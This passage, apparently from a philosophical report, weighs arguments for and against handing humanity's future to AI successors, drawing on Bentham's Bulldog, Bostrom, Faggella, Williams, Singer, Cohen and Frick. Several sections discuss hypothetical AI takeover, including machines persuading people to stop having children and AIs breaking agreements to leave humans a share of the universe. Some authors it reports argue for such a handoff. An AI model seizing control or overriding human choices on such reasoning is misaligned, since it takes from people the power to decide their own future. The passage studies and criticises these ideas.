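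He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that the unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The unguided world would then have less than a hundredth of the value of the best. These estimates are not based on any calculation, but they have large consequences.

Suppose his upper limits are exact and a failed handoff would produce a future worth nothing. If the optimal world is attainable, handing over is better than never handing over when the chance of success is above one in 100. If a compromise is the best available, the chance must be above one in ten. On these figures, even a gamble that would probably fail could be worth taking. The chance must be higher if failure could be worse than nothing, for example because the machines create vast suffering. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the chance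 of success must be better than even, or above about 55 per cent in the compromise case.

The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. Bentham's Bulldog says that in 500 years people will surely either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. If a delay loses little, even an enormous potential gain does not justify a risky handoff now, so his strict conditions are compatible with figures that seem to favour recklessness. However, he worries that efforts to block handoff in the short term might prevent it permanently.

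He supports the tenfold gaps with an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. A totalist might fill the universe with huge numbers of barely happy beings, which someone who believes in the welfare threshold could think worse than an empty universe. The threshold theorist's favourite world might have about 1 per cent of the value that a totalist thinks possible, so a small philosophical mistake could waste nearly all of the future's possible value.

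He draws here on Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which argues that much of the future's expected value lies in a narrow range of worlds close to the best. One of its arguments treats value as a product of several factors, so a low score on one reduces the value of the whole. In a made-up example, a future that scored 60 per cent on each of five factors would have less than 8 per cent of the possible value.

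The gaps shrink if value does not keep growing with the number of happy beings. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and kind civilisation already achieves most of what matters will deny that it has only a hundredth of the value of the best one. On that view, human error still does harm, but a handoff could gain too little to justify much risk.

### Alien values and the division of the cosmos

Even good moral reasoning might lead machines to conclusions people find horrible. Bentham's Bulldog mentions the "repugnant conclusion", the idea that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. People might fear a future run on such principles even if the principles were correct.

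His first reply is that humans and AIs could divide the universe. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and run them as they liked. AIs would use the rest for whatever mattered most morally. He thinks most people care little about what happens in distant galaxies, as long as it isn't ghastly. He admits that people might go on making serious moral errors in their own region, but he still thinks the compromise is worth making. He therefore treats human fallibility as a reason to limit what humans control, but not as a reason to end the species.

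*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses a similar proposal from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom supposed that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure. The best use of matter would then be "hedonium", whatever arrangement of it produces the most pleasure. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so a machine that followed the true morality would convert them too. Bostrom suggested turning almost the whole accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium, but keeping one preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans, other animals and their descendants.

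Bostrom's preserve is far larger than the solar system, which contains one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. But under either proposal, a utilitarian would give up almost nothing and most people would get nearly everything they care about, so both are attractive compromises.

It is less clear that the machines would keep to the bargain and leave people a galaxy. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sets out three conditions that must hold for any sufficiently intelligent machine to act morally whatever its designers intended: an objectively true morality exists, the machine can discover it, and knowing it compels the machine to act on it. He doubts that all three hold. If they did, and hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality, people could not reserve a galaxy, because they could no longer decide what the machine values.

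This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AIs to pursue whatever is objectively best. A strict maximiser would regard leaving humans even one solar system as a small waste. Humans would be sure of keeping their share only if morality required the machines to honour the agreement, or if the designers had made the agreement an exception to the machines' goal.

He also answers the fear of alien values by arguing that human values will change beyond recognition anyway. Keeping them roughly as they are for millions of years, he says, would require a frightening degree of control, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced their morality on every later society. If values drift, the ones that spread best will prevail, and these need not be good or even familiar. He argues that it would be better for careful reflection to guide the change.

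This shows that no one can reasonably demand that all of today's opinions persist into the future. But people can still care about how values change. Someone might welcome changes that her descendants reached by argument among themselves, but object to changes that machines made on their behalf.

The forces that Bentham's Bulldog fears would also act on his reflective AIs. Machines that devoted their resources to moral philosophy could lose out to machines that devoted everything to expansion. To prevent this, the reflective AIs would need lasting control over their rivals. They might be better than people at keeping such control, but the argument then depends on their power as well as their wisdom.

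He also compares alien moral truths to poison. A man about to drink from a glass has a reason to stop if he would refuse the drink once he knew what was in it. Likewise, people have a reason to pursue what they would want after better reflection. But the drinker wants to stay alive throughout, and learning about the poison only changes how he should do that. People who fear alien values worry about losing their aims, which the poison example does not address.

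### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who organised the symposium described earlier, cares more about what a mind is worth than how well it decides. His core argument is that consciousness and value are what matter, whoever has them. If a machine could have richer experience than people and spread it further, he thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create that machine, and people should be willing to let it take over. Bentham's Bulldog sides with him in a footnote, preferring a "worthy successor" to what Faggella calls an "eternal hominid kingdom".

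Like Shiller's argument, this argument doesn't depend on human wrongdoing, since a morally perfect humanity might still be a poorer carrier of consciousness than a machine. It does require the successor to be conscious, because an unconscious machine that spread through the galaxy would end the consciousness it was supposed to continue. Faggella and the journalist Robert Wright discussed sentience in Nonzero's *AI After Us* (2026).

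Even a conscious successor would not have to replace humans. If the universe has room for both, as the proposals to divide it assume, machines could spread consciousness to other galaxies while people stayed on Earth. Faggella's premises support creating such beings more clearly than they support giving them the Earth.

### Would any machine heir do?

Some philosophers also support creating artificial heirs because they think humanity is precious. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent human extinction. But if a slow disaster such as climate change made extinction likely, they would build humanoid robots to save part of that value. The robots would learn by imitating particular people, and an algorithm would help select which of those people's traits to pass on, such as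 rationality and an aversion to harming others.

Lavazza and Vilaça then consider what would happen if a superintelligent AI wiped out humanity before the robots were ready. They suggest that this AI could itself be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it, and it would contain much of what humanity had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel but had both good and bad descendants. They admit that nobody can know whether it would be the successor people would have wanted.

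Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, thinks an AI that destroyed humanity would probably not be a satisfactory heir. In the usual scenarios, this AI is a powerful and probably unconscious system that pursues a goal humans gave it, but in a way they never foresaw, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Its designers built it as a tool and never tried to give it moral standing or value of its own, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir.

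Erler's reply also applies to the argument of the researcher at the New York symposium, who was content for humans to disappear on the grounds that AI had learned from human text. A machine could know everything about human kindness without being kind, and it would learn about cruelty from the same texts. But the reply does not apply to every machine, since engineers might one day build AIs to be good and not merely useful. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to such AIs.

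Lavazza and Vilaça think even unconscious robots would preserve some value, because they could behave morally and might one day restart biological life. Erler doubts this and asks how many people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even with encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano. If few would choose that for themselves, a planet of such beings seems a poor replacement for humanity. Erler concludes that the proposal works much better as an argument for building conscious AI.

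### Carlsmith's wiser civilisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants AI to help people become wiser without replacing them. Faggella interviewed him in November 2025 for a podcast series on the posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. According to the episode notes for The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* (2025), Carlsmith sees the worthy successor as a civilisation that is growing wiser rather than a single entity. In this view, AI would be a set of tools that help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and be truer to what is good.

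Carlsmith accepts that people make moral mistakes and sees this as a reason to help them improve. Bentham's Bulldog would object that people ignore good advice, so they would go on making the same mistakes even with excellent advisers, and that human judgement may not improve enough before someone settles the future permanently. But he supports the objection mostly with examples of people ignoring other people's moral arguments. No one has yet seen how a society would respond to advisers that were reliably wiser than itself. People could also try Carlsmith's approach first without ruling out a later handoff.

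### What the case depends on

The argument for handing the future to machines needs all of these premises:

1. Some answers to moral questions are better than others, or at least there is a compromise among moral views that people have reason to accept.
2. The best futures are so much better than an ordinary human future that they justify the risk of a handoff.
3. Human beings would miss those futures even with wise machines to advise them. Humanity's moral record supports this premise more directly than any of the others.
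4. Engineers can build machines that judge moral questions better than people do and act on their judgements, and people can tell when they have succeeded.
5. The machines would stay good under competition, and neither they nor their owners would break whatever agreement protected humanity.
6. The quality of the decisions matters more than who makes them.

An argument for replacing humanity with machines must also show that the machines would have lives or experiences that are valuable for their own sake, and that they could not have them while leaving humanity a place to live.

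## The case for judging from a human point of view

Sutton asked his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, and Shiller treated people's attachment to humanity as a bias. Both suppose that people can set aside their human concerns and compare humanity fairly with whatever might replace it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied this in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published in 2006, three years after his death. He wrote about animals and imaginary aliens rather than machines, but his argument challenges every case for replacement that starts from an impartial judgement of humanity.

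### No cosmic scale

Williams begins with Renaissance writers who disagreed about how good human beings were but agreed that they mattered in the scheme of things. Petrarch began a tradition of praising human dignity. Luther thought people were wretchedly fallen, but also that their fate was a central concern to God. Much later, Bertrand Russell dwelt on how tiny and short-lived humanity is in a vast universe. Williams suspects that even Russell was ranking humanity on a cosmic scale, though very low.

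Williams thinks there is no cosmic scale of importance, so human activities cannot fall short on it. In his view, people's lives are important or unimportant only from somebody's point of view, and so far the only one available is the human one. People can put human beings first because humans are "more important to us", without believing that humans are more important absolutely.

If Williams is right, someone who calls human extinction a loss is not describing a fact about the universe that she could get wrong. She can value humanity for its own sake without claiming that it is the most precious thing in existence. But the same reasoning applies to successionists, so the great transition that Sutton sees in the history of the universe matters only to beings who care about it.

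### The charge of speciesism

Critics of human privilege reply that a preference without a reason is a prejudice. Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, according to *Science and Speciesism*. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word popular, likens speciesism to racism and sexism in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, and thinks people should give equal consideration to comparable interests, whoever has them.

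Williams replies that racism and sexism work differently from a preference for humans. Few racists thought that race alone was a sufficient reason for discrimination. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were false and served to keep the system going. By contrast, when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without needing a further reason.

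The Oxford ethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that this difference is accidental. A racist could treat race as a basic reason, and people could defend human privilege with bad excuses, such as the claim that only humans have souls. Grau (2016) replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, not how they must work. But the difference does not prove that human privilege is acceptable, as Williams himself admitted, because a racist who stopped making excuses would still be a racist.

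Williams also points out that animals cannot ask for or offer justifications, so the only question about them is how people should treat them. A white man who thought that was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. This difference is a better reason for separating speciesism from racism, but it would not apply to machines that could argue and act on principles. Such machines would be more like intelligent aliens, and Williams says that anyone who asked only how to treat those aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem.

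### Persons and suffering

Singer would ask about each individual's self-awareness, rationality, moral sense and autonomy instead of its species. He calls beings with enough of these qualities persons, and he thinks this explains why killing them is especially serious. Williams asks why these qualities should count when being human does not. If they count because people value them, then being human should count too, since people also value human beings. If they count because a world that contains them is simply better, the argument again assumes a cosmic scale of value.

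Judging beings by qualities such as self-awareness and reason could also favour humanity's successors. Grau quotes Savulescu's admission that on one version of this view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". On that version, a machine with more self-awareness and reason than any human would also have a stronger claim to live.

As a utilitarian, Singer ultimately explains the importance of persons by their capacity to suffer and to enjoy life. Many utilitarians picture an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks being such an observer would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who truly acted from that point of view would annihilate the planet if they could.

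Singer and Savulescu answer that this observer ignores happiness, which most utilitarians also count. Grau defends Williams with a scene from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau thinks a decent person who felt all the world's pain would find little consolation in its pleasures. That may be so, but someone overwhelmed by pain is a poor judge of whether anything could outweigh it. Doctors compare the suffering of many patients without feeling it all themselves. Benatar and May can likewise add up the harm people do without imagining an observer who feels it.

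### Whether critics need a cosmic view

Williams described his opponents as trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe", a phrase quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, objects that critics need not be doing this. Someone who says that humans are no more important than other animals is also judging from a human point of view, and may simply start from the belief that suffering is bad, whoever undergoes it. Someone who values complex cultures need not be expressing a prejudice for humans either, since she can value them in other animals too.

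This objection defeats any claim that critics of human privilege must believe in a cosmic point of view. People can be impartial between species because of something they care about as human beings, much as a referee can be impartial because she cares about the game. Grau more or less accepts this. He thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such, and can only point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his own.

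That leaves neither side with an advantage, which may disappoint defenders of humanity. But it is also a setback for successionists who present their view as the one that remains when people put their biases aside. Their impartiality is one human commitment among others, and they have to persuade people who also care about their children, their languages and the survival of their species.

### What "human" means

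Savulescu repeatedly complains that species is an arbitrary category. He says that being human is a matter of chromosomes or of being able to interbreed, and that neither has moral significance in itself. He imagines people discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most would probably not be very bothered, and he concludes that they care about something other than species.

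Grau concludes instead that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human, because the idea of a human being that matters in ordinary moral thought is older than biology and does not depend on genetics. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone, too, thinks Williams had more than a biological category in mind.

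Savulescu also argues that people show that they really value persons when they let patients with severe brain damage die. Grau answers with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who observed in 1978 that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no reason, feeling or moral sense, yet people do not regard it as meat. Another example, from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is that people think a child has a right to learn a language but don't think that even the cleverest chimpanzee has one. Diamond does not use such examples to excuse cruelty, and she worries that people underrate the moral status of animals.

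The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that a being's moral status depends on its own characteristics, not its species'. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), he rejects several attempts to show that all humans have a higher status than any animal because of their shared nature or way of life. He concedes that his view makes it hard to justify treating human and animal corpses differently, but asks whether the fault lies with the view or the custom. In *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, Kumar responds to an earlier book by McMahan, arguing that species can be relevant to whether killing is permissible.

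Diamond's example shows that people care about more than the qualities on Singer's list. It doesn't show that they are right to, because customs can be wrong, as slavery was. Grau's richer idea of the human also makes it harder to exclude machines. If silicon people would count as human because they live as humans do, a machine that grew up and lived among people might come to count too.

### How far loyalty can go

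Williams says that the ethical idea behind people's special concern for humans is loyalty to their species, or identification with it. One fear is that such loyalty could excuse anything. Savulescu traces this danger to Williams's theory of reasons, which holds that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what they already care about, could lead them to do it. He objects that, on this theory, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care for them, so "anything goes".

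Grau replies that deliberation and imagination can change what people care about, so indifferent parents may have reasons they have not yet recognised. This makes the theory much less permissive than Savulescu suggests, although it does not guarantee that every bigot could reason his way out of bigotry. Williams also thought loyalty was open to criticism. He warned about the lies and violence that often accompany loyalty to a group, and he accepted that critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat animals.

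In *Bernard Williams* (2013), McMahan allows that special relationships can strengthen reasons to help. A mother has more reason to help her own child than to help a stranger. But the fact that the stranger isn't her child doesn't weaken her reason not to kill him. Similarly, loyalty to humans might justify rescuing a human before an animal, but it could not justify tormenting the animal.

This is a strong objection to defending factory farming by appeal to loyalty, but a weaker one to defending humanity that way, because people who decline to create successors do not torment or kill anyone. If conscious machines already existed, however, loyalty to humanity would be a poor excuse for enslaving or destroying them.

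McMahan adds that belonging to the same species is a very weak tie, more like belonging to the same race than like being parent and child. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice between saving one person drowning on one side of a pier and two on the other. It may be permissible to save the one because he is your brother, but his being the same race as you would not justify it. Anyone who appeals to loyalty to humanity has to explain why it is more like loyalty to a brother than loyalty to a race.

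A defender of Williams could answer that racism has usually depended on false beliefs about other people, whereas someone can want humanity to survive without believing anything false about machines. She could add that human beings share institutions, stories and unfinished work that extinction would end. By giving these reasons to value the tie between humans, she accepts that loyalty needs some justification, but that justification can come from human life and does not require a cosmic scale of value.

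### The aliens' proposal

At the end of the lecture, Williams imagines visitors from space. If they are plainly hostile, people will try to defend themselves, and he considers this case ethically easy. He then supposes that the aliens are kind, reasonable and far more experienced than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's species or culture causes trouble, so they offer to painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their customs. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity".

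The collaborators may believe that true moral principles are ones that any rational being could accept. Williams supposes that the aliens, who know human history deeply, then conclude that humans cannot be reformed and that nothing will improve in this part of the universe until they are gone. He does not claim that the collaborators would have to agree. But if they were reluctant, he does not see how they could be sure their reluctance was not another self-serving prejudice, and he says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

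Singer replied in 2009 that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it highly implausible that a fair-minded, well-informed and far-sighted judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if one did, he said, people should reject their tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Savulescu says that self-interest might give people a rational justification for resisting even if morality required them to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone who believes in universal principles could have a moral justification for resisting.

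Singer's answer is consistent, and Williams offers no argument that would force him to abandon it. Grau suspects that the two sides have different moral sensibilities and that no argument will settle the matter. But Singer concedes very little to anyone who wants to replace humanity now. His concession applies only if people have good grounds to trust the judge and there is no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. The record of human cruelty that Dietrich and May describe does not establish either condition.

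### Whether people must first prove themselves reliable

The critic in the imagined case that opened this report said that a species with humanity's record was not fit to judge whether its end would be a loss. The critic wants people to prove that they judge well before they defend themselves. Williams's argument gives them two answers. First, they don't claim expert knowledge of humanity's value to the universe, so it doesn't matter that they lack it. Second, anyone who examined their judgement would have to rely on his own values, which would depend on a point of view as much as theirs do.

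Williams also quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who said of an attacking tiger, "I defend against him not my right, but myself." People can defend themselves without first showing that they deserve to live.

He thinks the search for such a justification can do harm. He warns that hopes for self-improvement can come dangerously close to self-hatred. People who hope to justify every aspect of humanity's hold on the world before a "higher court" will probably either deceive themselves into thinking they have succeeded or despise humanity when they see that they never will.

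Pugh and colleagues reply that wanting to improve ourselves need not mean hating what we are. This is surely true of most reforms, and Williams says that people can reflect on their reactions and change them to some extent. Williams's warning applies better to Dietrich, who asks humanity to justify its continued existence, than to Carlsmith, who wants people to become wiser. Even in Dietrich's case, the warning is about what a belief may do to people, which is not evidence that the belief is false.

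Williams's argument shows that people do not have to prove their judgement is reliable before they may prefer to survive, but it does not show that their judgement is reliable. Slaveholders also judged from a human point of view, and other people could still show that they were wrong. People may be mistaken about what extinction would involve, how machines would behave or what they themselves would want after more thought. On those questions, bias in their own favour still makes their judgement weaker evidence.

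If people need no outside permission to take their own side, neither would a machine that cared about its own kind. Stirner accepts this symmetry, since he says that a tiger that attacks him is also in the right. Williams suggests that humans and very different aliens might do best to agree to live apart and not attack each other. But if either side broke the agreement, nobody could use loyalty to decide who was right.

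### Who "we" are

Williams's argument depends heavily on the word "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that philosophers who analyse "our" moral language have to say whose language it is and why it should have authority over other societies. Critics can reasonably ask the same about Williams's "us", since Page, Sutton and Faggella are as human as their opponents. Williams allows for this disagreement, because the collaborators in his story are humans who argue with other humans. People can therefore start from a human point of view and reach opposite conclusions.

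Williams left open who counts as one of "us". In his description of the lecture, reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), he proposed to argue from what we care about and "to consider who might belong with 'us'". If machines could belong, loyalty to one's own might be a reason to welcome them.

The economist Robin Hanson argues for something like this in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says evolved things tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as descendants. In his general theory of natural selection, a thing's descendants are any later things that it causes to exist and that share its features, including its tendency to produce more such things. Both DNA and culture can pass features on, and Hanson thinks culture has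 driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. AIs are now inheriting as much human culture as they can.

This definition is so broad that Hanson accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones. He also counts novels and the authors they influence. He therefore adds that descendants most deserve indulgence when they inherit many of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do very well by these criteria.

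Readers who commented on the post objected that people do not care about descendants merely as descendants. They love particular people, and they care about humanity because of what humans have in common, such as human experience. A defender of Williams would similarly say that people recognise and act on the loyalty he describes, and that a technical definition cannot extend it to new beings. Hanson's claim that evolved creatures indulge their descendants also does not show that they are wise to do so.

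Hanson's own tests count against replacement. Human children are descendants too, and an AI that took their place would do them great harm. His contrast between rivals and descendants also becomes less clear once advanced AI exists. Children born today may spend most of their lives alongside it, competing with it for land, energy and power. Hanson says evolved creatures are wary of such rivals.

A defender of Williams should still admit that some machines might one day belong with "us". If they shared people's lives, cared about the same things and could be hurt or wronged, it would be hard to say that loyalty must always stop at the species boundary. Such machines would have a claim to a share of humanity's future, but humans would keep their own share, just as children keep their place in a family when their parents adopt another child.

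## The case that humanity is worth keeping despite its faults

Williams defended loyalty to humanity without claiming that humanity has earned it. Other philosophers have tried to explain what would be lost if humanity ended, and their answers do not depend on people behaving well. Dietrich and Shiller accept that human life contains valuable things, but they think better beings could supply them instead. So any defence of humanity has to explain what would be wrong with replacing humans with better beings.

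### Whether one person can replace another

The idea is easiest to test on individuals. Peter Singer has argued since 1979 that some beings are replaceable. He means that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if you create another whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the first one's life would have. He applied this to animals that are not self-aware, and later to human fetuses and newborns. He excluded persons because they want to go on living, and he thought creating someone else could not make up for thwarting that desire.

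The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, the preferences of a newly created person could not do so too. Singer replied that a new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt, so having plenty of water is no reason to make yourself thirsty.

In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that satisfying thirst only cancels a debt, but that satisfying the desires that give people a reason to stay alive does more than that. If satisfying a desire only ever cancelled a debt, no life could be better than neutral, and it would be wrong to have children. Singer avoids that result by adding that happiness is good whether or not anyone wanted it beforehand. But then the happiness of enough new people could outweigh one person's wish to live, which would make persons replaceable.

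McMahan thinks persons are irreplaceable for other reasons. A person has a strong interest in her future because it holds much good and because her memories, plans and character connect her closely to it. That interest gives us a stronger reason to save her than we have to create a happy stranger. He compares saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 with creating someone who will live to 60. Both acts add 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong.

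Even a strong interest could be outweighed if killing one person made room for a very large number of happier ones. McMahan therefore adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He thinks the constraint isn't absolute, but that with it in place, replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

This rules out a takeover in which machines kill everyone, however happy the machines would be. But it hardly affects Shiller's plan for a gradual end to births, which thwarts no one's interest in living because the people who would have come next never exist. McMahan also thinks there is a moral reason to create a better-off individual instead of a different, worse-off one. If the next generation could be either human or artificial, and the artificial one would have better lives, that reason would favour the machines and so support Shiller's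 plan.

McMahan also thinks there is a reason to create well-off individuals instead of nobody. This reason counts against Benatar's preference for ending humanity and leaving the planet empty, but a population of happy machines would satisfy it. So the value of each human being does not show that the species is irreplaceable.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, a difference like that between dying and being dead. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether there would be anything bad about being extinct.

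People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. Those who hold a further-loss view think the absence of humanity would also be bad. Pro-extinctionists, such as Benatar, think that absence would be an improvement, though most of them oppose killing anyone to achieve it.

Torres describes a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Three groups can agree that it gets worse as the deaths mount, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. Equivalence theorists think the badness levels off, further-loss theorists think it jumps, and pro-extinctionists think things start to get better. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the jump was enormous, with a much greater difference between 99 and 100 per cent of people dying than between peace and 99 per cent dying.

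In another of Torres's cases, similar to the one that opened this report, a superintelligent AI persuades everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. If the AI used good arguments and coerced nobody, an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

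Torres holds an equivalence view, with some sympathy for further-loss views, and still thinks that extinction in a catastrophe would be unimaginably terrible. People often comfort each other by saying "it's not the end of the world", but the last generations could not say that. Torres suggests that knowing humanity was ending could bring a kind of despair that ordinary disasters do not. This knowledge might also trouble people who had agreed to a peaceful ending, making it more painful than its planners supposed.

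Further-loss views do not automatically favour human beings. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, estimate that the universe could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> future people, assuming that these are digital people living in computer simulations. If extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent so much happiness, conscious machines could supply that happiness instead.

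Some definitions of humanity include such successors. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On Bostrom's definition, a machine that killed everyone would not have caused human extinction. People who agree that human extinction would be a disaster may therefore disagree completely about whether such successors should replace our species.

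### Cohen on keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher best known for his writing on equality and socialism, defended one kind of conservatism late in his life. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes it as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He objected to treating valuable things as if they mattered only for the amount of value they contained.

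*Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the bias with a story about Michelangelo. He has carved his *David* from a unique material, and then sees how to reuse it for a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. Cohen would want him to keep *David* because it has what Cohen calls particular value, the value something has as the particular valuable thing it is. Other things have personal value because of their relation to someone. A woman may keep her wedding dress when she could buy a finer one, because she was married in it.

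Cohen thought that human beings have value of both kinds. He asked whether he would want genetic engineers to eliminate envy, and said that he would not want to lose all of humanity's bad features, because they are "part of the package" that makes human beings the particular creatures that people cherish. He also gave "they are us" as a reason for preserving human beings. This is a direct answer to Dietrich, who wanted to copy the good parts of humanity and leave out the rest. But envy is a mild vice, and a slave trader's cruelty would be much harder to cherish as part of the package.

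Cohen's bias does not forbid every replacement. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which Cohen's essay appears, expresses the condition as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra value that *x* has because it exists. Replacement is then justified only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity is worth 100 units and the bias adds 20. A successor worth 110 should not replace humanity, but one worth 130 should. Cohen thought that people should regret the loss even then. His view makes replacement harder to justify, but Shiller could claim that the artificial creatures meet the condition, because he expects them to have much better lives than humans do.

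Bader also finds a puzzle in the formula. Once the successor exists, it gains the same kind of extra value. If that is again 20 units, the successor worth 110 now counts for 130, which is more than the 120 that humanity counted for. People should therefore lament the replacement beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, or at least not mind. Bader thinks it would be better to treat existing things as having a status that people must respect than to give them extra value. That would help defenders of humanity, since a successor's greater value would not by itself override this status, but they would have to show that the species has the status and not only its members.

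*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that people's judgements about Cohen's examples do not favour his thesis over more standard theories of value, although it offers another case that does for anyone who shares his attitude. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a thing's history explains much of why destroying it seems wrong. If Michelangelo had just finished his Eve and then thought of a better statue, destroying the Eve would seem less wrong, because no one would yet have a history with it. Human beings have a very long history with humanity, so this explanation may not weaken the case for keeping it.

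Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias by the pain of losing things people are attached to. People also become attached to things of roughly neutral value, so this could give them a reason to keep humanity even if its good and harm cancelled out. But if the pain of separation is all that matters, that reason would disappear once people no longer minded being replaced.

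### What there is to conserve

Cohen's argument faces a more basic problem when people apply it to a species that dies out gradually. Michelangelo has to destroy *David* to make Eve, but nobody destroys any existing person in a gradual replacement. Pugh and colleagues point out that only particular human beings exist, and that future ones do not exist yet. Cohen's bias can count against replacement only if humanity is itself an existing thing that people can lose.

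Another of Cohen's examples, All Souls College in Oxford, suggests how it could be. He was a fellow there and wanted the college to keep its character, though not to stay exactly the same. It survived the arrival of plumbing and electricity, but Pugh and colleagues imagine that a glass tower in the main quad would compromise it. A college outlasts all its members, and it could end without harming anyone if the fellows stopped electing new ones. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that people tend to think of humanity too as something like a corporate body, and not merely as all the humans who are alive.

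In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the Princeton philosopher Johann Frick defends the value of humanity and compares two reasons for wanting it to survive. One is that there will then be more happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future.

These reasons lead to different conclusions about replacing humanity with something better. If the number of happy lives matters, people should prefer whichever population will have more of them, human or not. If humanity itself has final value, a civilisation of happier machines does not preserve it, just as inventing a more expressive language does not save a dying one. Someone who accepts Frick's account could welcome the machines alongside people, since they might have final value too, and could even admit that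 their value might be greater, but would still count the end of humanity as a loss.

Frick assumes that never existing does not harm anyone and that people who never exist have no claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek dispute this in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If they are right, extinction may be worse than Frick allows because of all the people who would never be born. But possible machines might have claims to exist too, so this would not by itself favour a human future.

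Frick does not fully answer the harder question of what has to survive. As in the dispute between Savulescu and Grau, much depends on whether "humanity" means a biological species or a way of life that machines might carry on.

Religious believers have another reason to think that human worth does not depend on conduct. In Christian teaching, God made human beings in his own image, so every person has a dignity that no crime can take away. On this view, engineers could not give a machine the same dignity by making it kinder or more intelligent than people. Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept this. The teaching also most directly protects individuals, though a believer can extend it to the species by adding that human life is a gift which people have no right to end.

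The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion by a different route. According to Torres, Jonas thought that humans are the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility. If they disappeared, morality would no longer have a place in the physical world, so people have a duty to keep life with this capacity possible. Human wrongdoing does not refute this, because only beings capable of responsibility can be guilty of anything. But the argument only requires that some being have this capacity, so a machine that really had it could satisfy the argument too.

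### Scheffler on the people who come after us

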